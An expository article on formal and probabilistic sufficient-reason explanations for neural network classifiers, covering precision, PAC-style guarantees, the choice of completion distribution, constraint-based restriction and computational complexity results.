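# Formal explanations of neural network decisions with probabilistic guarantees

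## Sufficient reasons and why certainty is relaxed

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of input features that guarantees the decision: as long as those features keep their values, the network gives the same answer however the other features change. This is a mathematical claim, so a computer can in principle prove it or find a counterexample. Better-known methods, such as heat maps that colour the most important pixels of an image, provide no such guarantee. But strict formal explanations tend to be large, sometimes including most of the input, which is a practical drawback. Probabilistic versions allow a small share of exceptions so that the sets can be smaller.

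A classifier is a function *f* that assigns each input *x* to one of finitely many classes, and *f*(*x*) is its decision on *x*. The input has *d* features, such as pixels, table columns or the words of a text. An explanation is a subset *S* of those features. A completion of *S* is an input *y* that agrees with *x* on *S* and may differ from it anywhere else. The set *S* is a **sufficient reason** for the decision if

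*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every completion *y* of *S*.

The term "sufficient reason" comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Many papers instead use "abductive explanation" (AXp), or "prime implicant explanation" when every feature in the set is needed.

When the number of features is fixed, a sufficient reason always exists, because the whole input is one. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that a sufficient reason may not exist for text and graphs of varying size. If an explanation is a piece of text and a completion may add words around it, the one-word review "great" has no sufficient reason, because "not great" contains it and has the opposite sentiment. This problem does not arise when completions can only replace words in a text of fixed length.

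A set of features *C* is a **contrastive reason** if some input that differs from *x* only on features in *C* gets a different decision. If a set *S* contains no feature from *C*, this input agrees with *x* on *S* but gets a different decision, so *S* is not sufficient. Every sufficient reason therefore contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and any set that does so is sufficient.

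Sufficiency is all or nothing. **Precision** measures how close a set comes:

precision(*S*) = Pr( *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) | *y* agrees with *x* on *S* ),

where *y* is a random input from some stated distribution. The simplest distribution draws every feature independently and uniformly from its possible values, and then precision is just the share of completions that keep the decision. A set is a **probabilistic sufficient reason** at threshold τ if its precision is at least τ, so τ = 0.95 permits one exception in twenty. Much of the literature writes δ for this threshold and speaks of a "δ-relevant set" or a "weak probabilistic abductive explanation". Setting τ = 1 brings back the strict definition, provided the distribution gives every completion a positive probability.

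### A three-variable example

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, illustrate how a neural network can compute a logical formula with a function of three yes/no features:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃.

The network needs three units of the common ReLU type, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero:

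*f* = 1 − ReLU( 1 − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − *x*₃) ).

The first inner unit outputs 1 only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1. The second outputs 1 only when *x*₃ is 0. The outer unit outputs 1 only when both inner units output 0, so subtracting its output from 1 gives the OR of the two inner units.

The function has the value 1 at the input (1,1,1). With completions drawn uniformly, one can compute the precision of every feature set by hand because there are only eight possible inputs.

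| Features fixed at 1 | Completions with value 1 | Precision | At least τ = 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 | no |
| {1} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | yes |
| {2} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | yes |
| {3} | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | no |
| {1,2} | 2 of 2 | 1 | yes |
| {1,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | no |
| {2,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | no |
| {1,2,3} | 1 of 1 | 1 | yes |

Both {1,2} and {1,2,3} have precision 1, but feature 3 is unnecessary, so {1,2} is the only minimal sufficient reason. The contrastive reasons give the same result. Changing either *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone flips the value to 0, so a sufficient reason must contain both, while changing *x*₃ alone has no effect. With a threshold of τ = 0.7, {1} is enough, which is half the size of {1,2}.

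The table also shows that fixing one more feature can lower precision. Precision falls from 3/4 for {1} to 1/2 for {1,3}, and the drop from the empty set to {3} is even larger. This happens because half of all random inputs have *x*₃ = 0 and get the value 1 whatever the other features are, and fixing *x*₃ at 1 excludes them all. Strict sufficiency is monotone, since adding a feature to a sufficient reason only removes completions, all of which had the right decision anyway. Because precision lacks this property, small probabilistic explanations are much harder to find.

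An explanation can be small in two senses. A **smallest** explanation has the fewest features of any set that qualifies. A **subset-minimal** explanation has no proper subset that qualifies, although a different set may have fewer features. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives an example in which a university admissions classifier uses four features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. For an applicant with all four, each of these sets is a sufficient reason: (1) work experience and good grades; (2) work experience, a first application and the exam; (3) a first application, the exam and good grades. All three are subset-minimal, but only the first is smallest.

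A **locally minimal** explanation stops qualifying if any single feature is removed. For strict explanations this is equivalent to being subset-minimal, but Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) stress in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that it is weaker for probabilistic ones, because a set can fail after losing one feature and qualify again after losing two. Suppose two features can each be red, green or blue, and a classifier answers yes when both are red or neither is. At the input (red, red), fixing both features gives precision 1, fixing one gives 1/3, and fixing none gives 5/9. With τ = 0.5, the pair is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because the empty set also qualifies.

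### From prime implicants to neural networks

The strict notion is older than machine learning. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a function is a list of variable settings that guarantees the function is true, and a prime implicant is one that loses this guarantee if any setting is removed. Shih and colleagues used prime implicants to explain single decisions of Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and output yes if it is above a cut-off. Their method first compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests that gives exactly the same outputs, and then finds the prime implicants whose settings match the input.

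Prime implicant explanations are already long in their case study, where a classifier predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, with 91% accuracy. One Republican's classification has 30 such explanations, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. Over all possible inputs, the classifier has 506 explanations, none with fewer than nine votes and most with ten.

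*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended sufficient reasons to neural networks. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it; here the observation is the decision and the hypotheses are the feature values. The procedure starts with the whole input and tries to drop the features one at a time, removing each permanently if a solver proves that the remaining ones still entail the decision. The features left at the end form a subset-minimal explanation.

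On tabular data sets with 9 to 32 features, the average explanation kept between 28.5% and 86.7% of the features, depending on the data set, with a mean of 60.5%. Explanations also varied widely within a data set. On one with 14 features, a single feature was enough for some inputs, while for others none could be removed. Ignatiev and colleagues also tested very small networks that distinguished between two handwritten digits from MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The explanations kept 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. The procedure tried to remove pixels from the top left corner first, so the remaining pixels were mostly at the bottom of the image. Such an explanation is logically correct but gives a reader little idea of why the network classifies an image as a 3.

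The size of an explanation depends on the classifier as well as on the definition. For the same Republican's votes, the explanations for four neural networks contained three to five votes, while the explanation for the Bayesian classifier contained nine.

### Why strict reasons grow

An explanation that fixes 500 of 784 pixels leaves 284 free. Even if each free pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10⁸⁵ completions, and the fixed pixels are not a sufficient reason if even one completion changes the decision. Almost none of these completions look like digits. The network was not trained on such images, so it may give some of them the other label.

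Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with adversarial patches, small image regions designed to change a classifier's output. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) built patches that work in any scene and almost anywhere in view, and make the classifier output a class the attacker chooses. LaVAN, a 2018 attack described in *Filtered-ViT* (2025), needs as little as 2% of the image and does not have to touch the main object. The pixels under a working patch form a contrastive reason, so every sufficient reason must include at least one of them. If patches work all over the image, a sufficient reason must therefore include pixels from all over the image, even when the object that led to the original decision is small.

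Taken literally, this argument shows that an explanation must be scattered, but not that it must be large. About fifty non-overlapping patches, each covering 2% of the image, fit into a picture, and fixing one pixel in each would satisfy the requirement. Most of the growth in explanation size must come from the free pixels changing together. An attacker with one patch repaints only 2% of the image, while an explanation that fixes a third of the image allows every possible repainting of the other two thirds.

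Newer architectures seem to resist patches better. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches succeeded against the vision transformer ViT-B/16 only 0.71% of the time alone and 5.70% of the time with added impulse noise. The accuracy of ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, fell to 3.40% under patches with Gaussian noise. However, *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis et al., 2025) found that patches designed for convolutional networks carry over to transformers, with resilience depending strongly on how the model was pre-trained. In any case, a low success rate is not much help for strict explanations, because it covers only the patches tested, while a sufficient reason has to hold under all possible patches.

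The reader's cognitive limits are the other half of the problem. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites classic psychological findings that people hold about seven separate items in short-term memory and can process only four or five interacting variables. The second limit may be too high. In the experiment reported in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions that required them to consider all variables jointly. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five their answers were no better than chance.

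It is less clear how far this applies to feature sets, because a sufficient reason is a plain list of conditions that a person can check one by one. A user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues provides more direct evidence for explanations made of visual concepts, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses that study as its standard. Participants were most accurate with at most eight concepts per explanation, and the largest group preferred fewer than sixteen.

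Counting pixels probably overstates the burden on a viewer, who takes in a patch of pixels as one shape. Memory research accounts for such grouping, as when the letters CIAFBINSA become easier to remember once read as CIA, FBI, NSA. But grouping adds its own difficulty. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, had people use sets of rules to recommend recipes and medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. Named columns in a table can't be grouped the way pixels can, so a reader has to take in twenty conditions separately.

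### Letting a few exceptions through

Wäldchen and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2019, proposed relaxing the definition so that the features no longer have to guarantee the decision for every completion. Their δ-relevant set is a set of features whose precision, under uniform random completions, reaches a chosen threshold. They proposed this because strict explanations can be large in high dimensions, and because practical methods were already relaxing the requirement without the theory. Programs that look for important features commonly randomise the rest and measure how often the output changes, which amounts to estimating precision.

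The closest of these methods is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018. An anchor is a rule, usually a set of fixed features, under which the decision stays the same with high probability for random inputs near the original. Shih and colleagues described anchors as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations. They also linked them to the "same-decision probability", which Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010. This is the probability that a decision based on some observed features would stay the same if the rest were observed. A prime implicant explanation always has a same-decision probability of 1.

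Relaxing certainty can make explanations considerably shorter. Koriche and colleagues give an invented example in which the strict explanation for a loan approval has six conditions, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and employment. The income and debt conditions alone might have a precision of 0.98, meaning that 2% of random applicants who meet both would be turned down. Izza and colleagues describe a small decision tree in which a strict explanation needs two of the three features, but fixing only one of those two preserves the decision for 15 of the 16 ways to fill in the other two features.

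When certainty is relaxed, the reader no longer knows where the exceptions lie. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and a classifier reports a fault when exactly one switch is off. With all switches on, it reports no fault. The only sufficient reason is the full set of 20, because turning off any single switch changes the verdict. Yet under uniform random completions, the empty set has a precision of 1 − 20/2²⁰, or about 0.99998. It therefore passes any threshold likely to be set, even though it shows only that "no fault" is the usual answer.

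The 20 exceptions are also the inputs closest to the original input, each differing from it by one switch, and uniform sampling almost never draws them. If each switch instead turned off with probability 1/20, most completions would stay near the original, and the precision of the same empty set would be about 0.62.

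## What a probabilistic guarantee states

A typical guarantee for a probabilistic explanation has the form "with confidence 1−δ, this explanation has precision at least τ−ε". Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, give an algorithm that returns a feature set *S* with this property:

Pr( precision(*S*) ≥ τ − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The threshold τ is the precision the user asks for. The tolerance ε is how far the algorithm's estimate of precision may be from the true value, and the failure probability δ is the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. Precision is itself a probability, so the formula contains one probability inside another.

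### One probability over inputs, one over runs

The inner probability concerns inputs. Once the network, the input, the set *S* and the distribution of completions are fixed, precision is a single number, such as 0.96, even if nobody knows it. The outer probability concerns the algorithm's random choices. An algorithm that estimates precision from random completions may draw an unrepresentative sample and accept a set whose true precision is only 0.6. With δ = 0.01, each run has at most a 1% chance of such an error.

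A longer computation can make ε and δ as small as the user likes, but it cannot remove the completions that change the decision. If *S* has precision 0.96, these make up 4% of all completions however long the algorithm runs.

Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the tolerance. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on anchors, uses the term for rules that have high precision with high probability. Its threshold is 1−ε, so ε is the permitted share of exceptions there, not an estimation error. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the Anchors method by reusing earlier rules, uses τ and δ as defined here and has no ε in its definition.

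Suppose an explanation leaves 20 yes/no features free, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill them in. If all of these are equally likely, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Guarantee | Settings | Exceptions allowed | Share of runs in which it may be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | τ = 1 | 0 | none |
| Probabilistic, computed exactly | τ = 0.95 | 52,428 | none |
| Probabilistic, estimated | τ = 0.95, ε = 0.02, δ = 0.01 | 73,400 | 1% |

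In the 1% of runs where the bound fails, there is no limit on the number of exceptions. Setting τ = 1 in the last row would not make the guarantee strict either, because with the same ε there could still be up to 20,971 exceptions even if the algorithm finds none in its sample.

The guarantee includes ε because the algorithm can only compare an estimate of the precision with τ. If the estimate is within ε of the truth, every accepted set has precision at least τ−ε and every rejected set has precision below τ+ε. Sets in between may be accepted or rejected. If ε is 0.02, a user who needs a true precision of 0.95 can raise the cut-off to 0.97, but the algorithm may then reject some sets with precisions of almost 0.99. The error also affects minimality. With the cut-off at 0.95, the algorithm may keep a feature even though dropping it would have left a precision of nearly 0.97. Wäldchen and colleagues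 note that sampling has trouble only with such borderline sets, and that in practice it may not matter whether they are accepted.

The confidence must also hold for the whole search. An algorithm that tries to drop each of *d* features makes *d* estimates, and one bad estimate can make the result wrong. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva therefore give each estimate a failure probability of δ/*d*, which keeps the total at or below δ. For a 784-pixel image and δ = 0.05, each estimate's failure probability is about 0.00006. Their δ applies to each explanation separately, so a bank that explains 10,000 decisions with δ = 0.01 should expect up to 100 explanations to fail the guarantee, without knowing which ones.

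### Tolerance as a difference or a factor

With a difference tolerance, the estimate lies between *p*−ε and *p*+ε, where *p* is the true precision. With a factor tolerance, it lies between *p*/(1+ε) and (1+ε)*p*. Sampling usually gives a difference tolerance, while approximate model counting, which estimates how many completions satisfy a logical formula, gives a factor tolerance.

The factor bound is stronger than the difference bound, as Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva say, because it allows an error of at most ε*p*, which never exceeds ε since *p* is at most 1. The gain is large when *p* is small. At *p* = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the estimate must lie between 0.0095 and 0.0105 under the factor bound, but can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.06 under the difference bound. Acceptable explanations, however, have precisions near 1, where ε*p* and ε are almost equal.

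A factor bound is much more useful when it applies to the failure rate, 1 − precision, which Koriche and colleagues call the relevance error and try to minimise for a given number of features. Suppose an algorithm estimates a failure rate of 0.5% (a precision of 0.995) and ε is 0.05.

| Tolerance | True precision | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.05 on precision | 0.945 to 1 | 0 to 5.5% |
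| Factor of 1.05 on precision | 0.948 to 1 | 0 to 5.2% |
| Factor of 1.05 on failure rate | 0.9948 to 0.9952 | 0.476% to 0.525% |

With either bound on precision, the true failure rate could be zero or more than ten times the estimate. The bound on the failure rate limits the error to a twentieth of the rate. A difference bound would need a tolerance of about 0.00025 to be as tight. That tolerance is 200 times smaller, so under the simplest sample-size formula, which grows with 1/ε², it would require 40,000 times as many samples.

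A model counter can provide the better bound if it counts the exceptions, meaning the completions that change the decision. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva count the completions that keep it, so their factor applies to precision. Counting exceptions would also show whether there are any, because an estimate that is correct up to a factor is zero exactly when the true count is zero. An estimate of zero would therefore establish a strict sufficient reason with confidence 1−δ, which a sample without exceptions never does because it may have missed rare ones.

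Any tolerance on precision is best compared with 1−τ, the share of exceptions the user is willing to accept. With a threshold τ of 0.99 and a difference tolerance of 0.05, the guaranteed precision is only 0.94, which allows six times as many exceptions as the user asked for.

### Which completions count

Precision is defined only with respect to a probability distribution over the completions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines it for any distribution and studies two common types in detail. In an independent distribution, each feature takes its values with fixed probabilities, regardless of the other features. In an empirical distribution, an input's probability is its frequency in a dataset.

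*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that most work on formal explanations assumes, usually implicitly, that every input is possible and equally likely.

The choice of distribution can matter more than the choice of features. In the three-variable example, (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR NOT *x*₃ at the input (1,1,1), the empty set has precision 5/8 and {1} has 3/4 under uniform completions. If *x*₃ is instead 0 in 90% of completions and the other two features are distributed as before, the precision of the empty set rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925, and that of {1} to 0.95. At τ = 0.9, this change alone reduces the smallest explanation from {1,2} to the empty set.

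When one class dominates, the empty set can meet the required precision, as with the 20-switch fault detector. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) lists non-triviality, meaning that no explanation is empty, among the properties a method should have. All the strict methods it compares have this property, because a strict explanation can be empty only if the decision never varies. Probabilistic methods don't guarantee it. A reader therefore needs to know the precision of the empty set to judge how much the listed features add.

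Uniform completions of an image are mostly noise, so a precision of 0.95 on them is weak evidence of how the network behaves in normal use. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) instead draws completions from a generative model of the data. The model is a probabilistic circuit, which can quickly fill in the free pixels to fit the fixed ones. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the Anchors method looked for explanations with a precision of at least 0.95, but their precision was much lower on completions from the generative model.

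The paper concludes that Anchors is overconfident. That may be too harsh, since Anchors estimates precision under its own distribution of inputs near the original, and the same set can have a different precision under the generative model's distribution. The generative model may also assign the wrong probabilities to images, and neither ε nor δ covers that error.

A fixed dataset avoids both noise and modelling, but it fails badly with real-valued features. Suppose a table lists 1,000 loan applicants with their exact incomes, and no two incomes are the same. Fixing one applicant's income leaves only that applicant's row, so the precision is 1 and "income is 41,237.18" is a perfect one-feature explanation. The same is true for every other applicant in the table. For a new applicant whose income is not in the table, no row matches and the precision is undefined. Grouping incomes into a few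 ranges helps because many rows then share a value, but the result depends on the range boundaries.

Datasets can mislead even with yes/no features. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that computes (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR (*x*₃ AND *x*₄), with a dataset of six rows. In both rows where *x*₁ is 1, *x*₂ is also 1, so fixing *x*₁ at 1 guarantees the decision on the dataset, but its precision under uniform completions is only 5/8.

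The advantage of datasets is speed. Testing whether a set of features is sufficient on *m* rows with *n* features takes on the order of *mn* steps, for any classifier. But the explanations lose what Cooper and Amgoud call coherence, the property that explanations of opposite decisions never apply to the same input. For example, a dataset without unusual animals might support the explanations that a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, but both explanations apply to a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

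Probabilistic explanations allow exceptions by design, so they can be incoherent under any distribution. Izza and colleagues object to heuristic methods for a similar reason. They argue that an explanation that fits both approved and declined loans gives no insight into why the bank declined one of them. Taken literally, this objection rules out every threshold below 1, including those in their own work. It is more defensible as an objection to explanations whose share of exceptions is unknown.

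Finally, an explanation can be limited to inputs near the original. One way is to use a distribution that makes nearby completions more likely than distant ones. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) instead lets each free feature change by at most a radius *r* and requires the decision to stay the same throughout that region. This guarantee has no exceptions and needs no distribution, but it covers only that region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *r* is 0.1, for example, it does not cover images in which a white pixel turns black.

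### Excluding impossible inputs

One compromise is to keep the strict definition but ignore inputs that cannot occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that decides which students get an interview, based on which of four courses (L, K, P and A) they took. For a student who took only P and A, the only sufficient reason is "did not take L, took P, took A". However, P is a prerequisite for A, so anyone who took A must have taken P, and the condition on P is redundant.

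Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract such rules automatically from training data, such as the rule that anyone listed as a husband is also listed as married. They keep only rules that hold for every row of the data, then look for features that guarantee the decision on all inputs that satisfy the rules. They tested this on several kinds of classifier, including small binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for these networks.

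| Dataset | Features | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 65 | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| compas (reoffending) | 16 | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| lending | 35 | 4.36 | 2.49 |
| recidivism | 29 | 7.01 | 4.01 |

These reductions are comparable to those a lower threshold can produce, and the explanations still have no exceptions among inputs that obey the rules. The average computing time per explanation for binarized networks also fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds.

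Excluding impossible inputs also changes how heuristic methods are judged. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) searched the full input space for counterexamples to explanations of boosted-tree classifiers. On four of five datasets, more than 80% of the explanations from Anchors had at least one counterexample. Such figures have damaged the reputation of heuristic methods, although a counterexample does not refute a rule with a claimed precision of only 0.95.

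Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on binarized networks. Only 6.57% of the explanations from Anchors were strictly correct over all inputs, but 70.1% were strictly correct over the inputs that satisfied the learned rules. So for nearly two thirds of the explanations, every counterexample broke a learned rule.

The first argument against restriction is that the rules have exceptions. The average rule was about 99% accurate on held-out data, but the method extracted almost 2,000 rules per dataset, so a new input can easily violate one of them. If the explanation needed that rule, the guarantee does not cover the input. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that lists the rules each explanation relies on, so that a person can check whether they make sense.

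Explanations restricted to possible inputs can name features that the classifier ignores. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that reads only *x*₁ and outputs yes when it is 0. If every possible input with *x*₂ = 0 also has *x*₁ = 0, then "*x*₂ is 0" guarantees a yes on all possible inputs. In another example, the classifier reads one feature out of *n*, but a constraint ties that feature to how many of the others are 1. With 21 features, one decision has 184,757 subset-minimal explanations, and only one of them names the feature that the classifier uses. Cooper and Amgoud remove the extra explanations by preferring those that cover more of the possible inputs, but checking that no better explanation exists is computationally harder than checking ordinary sufficiency.

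Much of this dispute arises because people use explanations for two different purposes. A developer who wants to know what the network computes should include impossible inputs, since they can reveal whether the network uses *x*₁ or *x*₂. Someone who wants to predict its decisions on ordinary cases has little reason to consider married bachelors or pregnant men. Security is a separate matter, because an attacker may submit inputs that never occur in honest use.

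### What the guarantee leaves open

Even a strict sufficient reason can explain a wrong decision. If a network classifies an image of a 3 as an 8, the explanation is a set of pixels whose values guarantee the output 8. The binarized networks that Yu and colleagues explained classified about 80% of test cases correctly on average, and their wrong decisions on the other 20% also have sufficient reasons.

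The features need not cause anything outside the network. If income is part of the reason for approving a loan, fixing it and the other listed features preserves the approval. No analysis of the network can show whether higher incomes make borrowers more likely to repay.

High precision is also weak protection against an adversary, who can search for exceptions instead of sampling at random. In the 20-switch example, finding an exception to the empty set takes more than 50,000 uniform random draws on average, but an attacker can find one on the first try by turning off any switch.

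## How hard the exact problem is

Finding the smallest probabilistic sufficient reason requires choosing a set of features and determining its precision, and both are hard for neural networks. Random sampling removes most of the difficulty of determining precision, but choosing the features remains hard, as does estimating the size of the smallest set.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly computing time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm is efficient if its time grows at most polynomially, for example like *d*² or *d*³, so trying all 2ᵈ feature sets is not efficient. Most complexity classes consist of yes/no questions, and the question here is whether some set of at most *k* features has precision at least τ. Finding the smallest set with that precision also answers this question, so it is at least as hard.

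| Class | Which questions it contains | Example for a network *f* and a feature set *S* |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time | Does *f* classify this image as a 3? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check | Does some completion of *S* change the decision? |
| coNP | Every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check | Is *S* a strict sufficient reason? |
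| #P | The answer is the number of valid proofs | How many completions of *S* change the decision? |
| PP | The answer is "yes" if more than half of the possible proofs are valid | Do more than half of the completions of *S* keep the decision? |

In the NP example, the proof is a completion that changes the decision. The same completion proves that the answer to the coNP question is "no".

The answer to a PP question can depend on a single completion. With 20 free yes/no features, 524,288 completions are exactly half of the total and 524,289 are more than half. No small sample is enough to distinguish these two cases.

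A problem is **complete** for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Most hardness results below assume that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture that implies SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm.

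An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step. NP with a PP oracle, written NPᴾᴾ, contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check using that oracle. NP with an NP oracle is called Σ₂ᵖ.

### Finding the smallest set exactly

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Boolean circuit's decision has a probabilistic sufficient reason of at most *k* features is NPᴾᴾ-complete under uniform completions. This holds for every fixed threshold τ strictly between 0 and 1. The result extends to neural networks because ReLU units can compute AND, OR and NOT gates, as in the three-variable example, using only weights and biases of −1, 0 and 1.

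The NP part of the difficulty comes from the number of candidate sets, and the PP part from checking a single candidate. Deciding whether a given set of ten pixels has precision at least 0.95 is a PP-complete problem, whereas a proposed solution to SAT is easy to verify. The theorem excludes τ = 1 because a single counterexample refutes a strict sufficient reason, which puts the check in coNP.

The hardness proof starts from E-Maj-Sat, the standard complete problem for NPᴾᴾ. The problem is to decide whether a formula's first *m* variables can be set so that more than half of the settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. Finding an explanation is a similar problem, but Wäldchen and colleagues had to overcome three differences.

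In E-Maj-Sat one chooses the values of variables, whereas an explanation takes its values from the input and only chooses which ones to fix. The proof gives each of the *m* variables two copies, one with the value 0 in the input and one with the value 1. Fixing the first copy amounts to setting the variable to 0, and fixing the second amounts to setting it to 1. The new function returns the formula's value if the copies agree in every pair. If they disagree anywhere, random completions give 0 and 1 equally often. If one copy in each pair is fixed and the formula is true for a share *p* of the remaining settings, then

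precision = 1/2 + (*p* − 1/2) / 2ᵐ.

This is above 1/2 exactly when *p* is.

The second obstacle is that an explanation may fix any features, while E-Maj-Sat allows only certain variables to be set. The proof gives each permitted feature a partner and adds, for each pair, a condition that is certain to hold if either feature is fixed and otherwise holds with probability 3/4. The limit on the size of the explanation equals the number of pairs. Leaving three pairs unfixed would reduce the precision to at most (3/4)³, or about 0.42, which is below 1/2, so an explanation can fix at most two features outside the pairs. The proof makes those two useless by replacing each remaining variable with three new ones and using only whether an odd number of them are 1, which stays random when two of the three are fixed.

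Finally, the proof converts E-Maj-Sat's threshold of one half to the explanation problem's threshold of τ. For example, joining the function by OR to an independent one that is true 90% of the time raises a precision of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Joining them by AND lowers the precision instead. The proof tunes the extra function finely enough to distinguish an original precision of more than half from one of exactly half.

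Explanations that assign weights to features are hard to compute too. Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the most precise linear explanation with at most *k* non-zero weights is also NPᴾᴾ-hard when the model is a neural network.

### Assuming a gap in precision

The formula above shows how delicate the hard cases are. With *m* = 20, the precision differs from 1/2 by less than one part in two million. Since such borderline sets rarely matter in practice, Wäldchen and colleagues also study an easier version with a gap γ. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some set of at most *k* features has precision at least τ, and "no" if every such set has precision below τ − γ. In between, either answer is acceptable. To check one candidate, it draws

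*n* = ⌈2 ln 3 / γ²⌉

random completions and accepts the set if the share that keeps the decision is at least τ − γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, each check is wrong with probability at most 1/3. For γ = 0.05 this takes 879 completions, however many features the input has. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million takes 11,053.

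BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. With the gap, checking a candidate is in this class, which lowers the difficulty of the whole problem from NPᴾᴾ to NP with a BPP oracle. The number of candidates stays the same.

### Approximating the smallest size

Wäldchen and colleagues show that finding a set only somewhat larger than necessary is also hard in general. For any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor of *d*¹⁻ᵅ unless P = NP. This holds even with a gap in precision, and even if the algorithm only has to return the set's size.

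The proof encodes a SAT problem in the function and adds many extra features. For example, given a formula with 10 variables and a threshold of τ = 0.95, it replaces each variable with the AND of eight new features, for a total of 80. It then joins the result by OR to the AND of another 10,001 features. The input to be explained is the one in which every feature is 1.

- If some assignment satisfies the formula, fix all eight features for each variable that is true in the assignment and leave the rest free. A variable that should be false then comes out true only when all eight of its features happen to be 1, which has probability 1/256. The precision is at least 1 − 10/256, or about 0.96, with at most 80 features.
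- If no assignment satisfies the formula, only the second part can make the function true. Any set of 10,000 or fewer features leaves at least one of the 10,001 free, so its precision is at most 1/2.

An algorithm that estimated the smallest size within a factor of 125 could distinguish these cases and so decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Adding more extra features rules out larger factors, up to *d*¹⁻ᵅ.

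For an image with 784 pixels, the whole image is at most 784 times larger than the smallest explanation. With α = 0.1, the excluded factor is 784⁰·⁹, or about 403. A guarantee that weak would let an algorithm return 403 pixels when one is enough.

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, restates the result as a problem of telling two extreme cases apart. For every β > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish inputs where at most *d*ᵝ features give precision 1 − β from inputs where no set of fewer than *d* − *d*ᵝ features reaches precision β. With 784 pixels and β = 1/4, the first case is that some set of at most five pixels has precision 0.75, and the second is that no set of 778 or fewer reaches 0.25. These figures only illustrate how far apart the cases are, because the theorem is about growth with *d* and doesn't prove anything about images of one particular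 size.

### Strict explanations

Strict explanations are easier by this measure, though still hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that for ReLU networks, checking a strict sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and deciding whether one with at most *k* features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Researchers widely believe that counting problems are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ. If so, allowing exceptions, which makes explanations shorter, also makes the smallest one harder to find. Dropping features one at a time finds a subset-minimal strict explanation with only *d* checks, but this can fail for probabilistic explanations because precision is not monotone.

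The hardness does not require deep networks. Barceló and colleagues' lower bounds all hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

They also show that counting completions is #P-complete for networks and that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the count within a small factor. Such an approximation would reveal whether a formula has any solution. Sampling can still succeed because its error is measured as a difference, which makes one solution practically the same as none.

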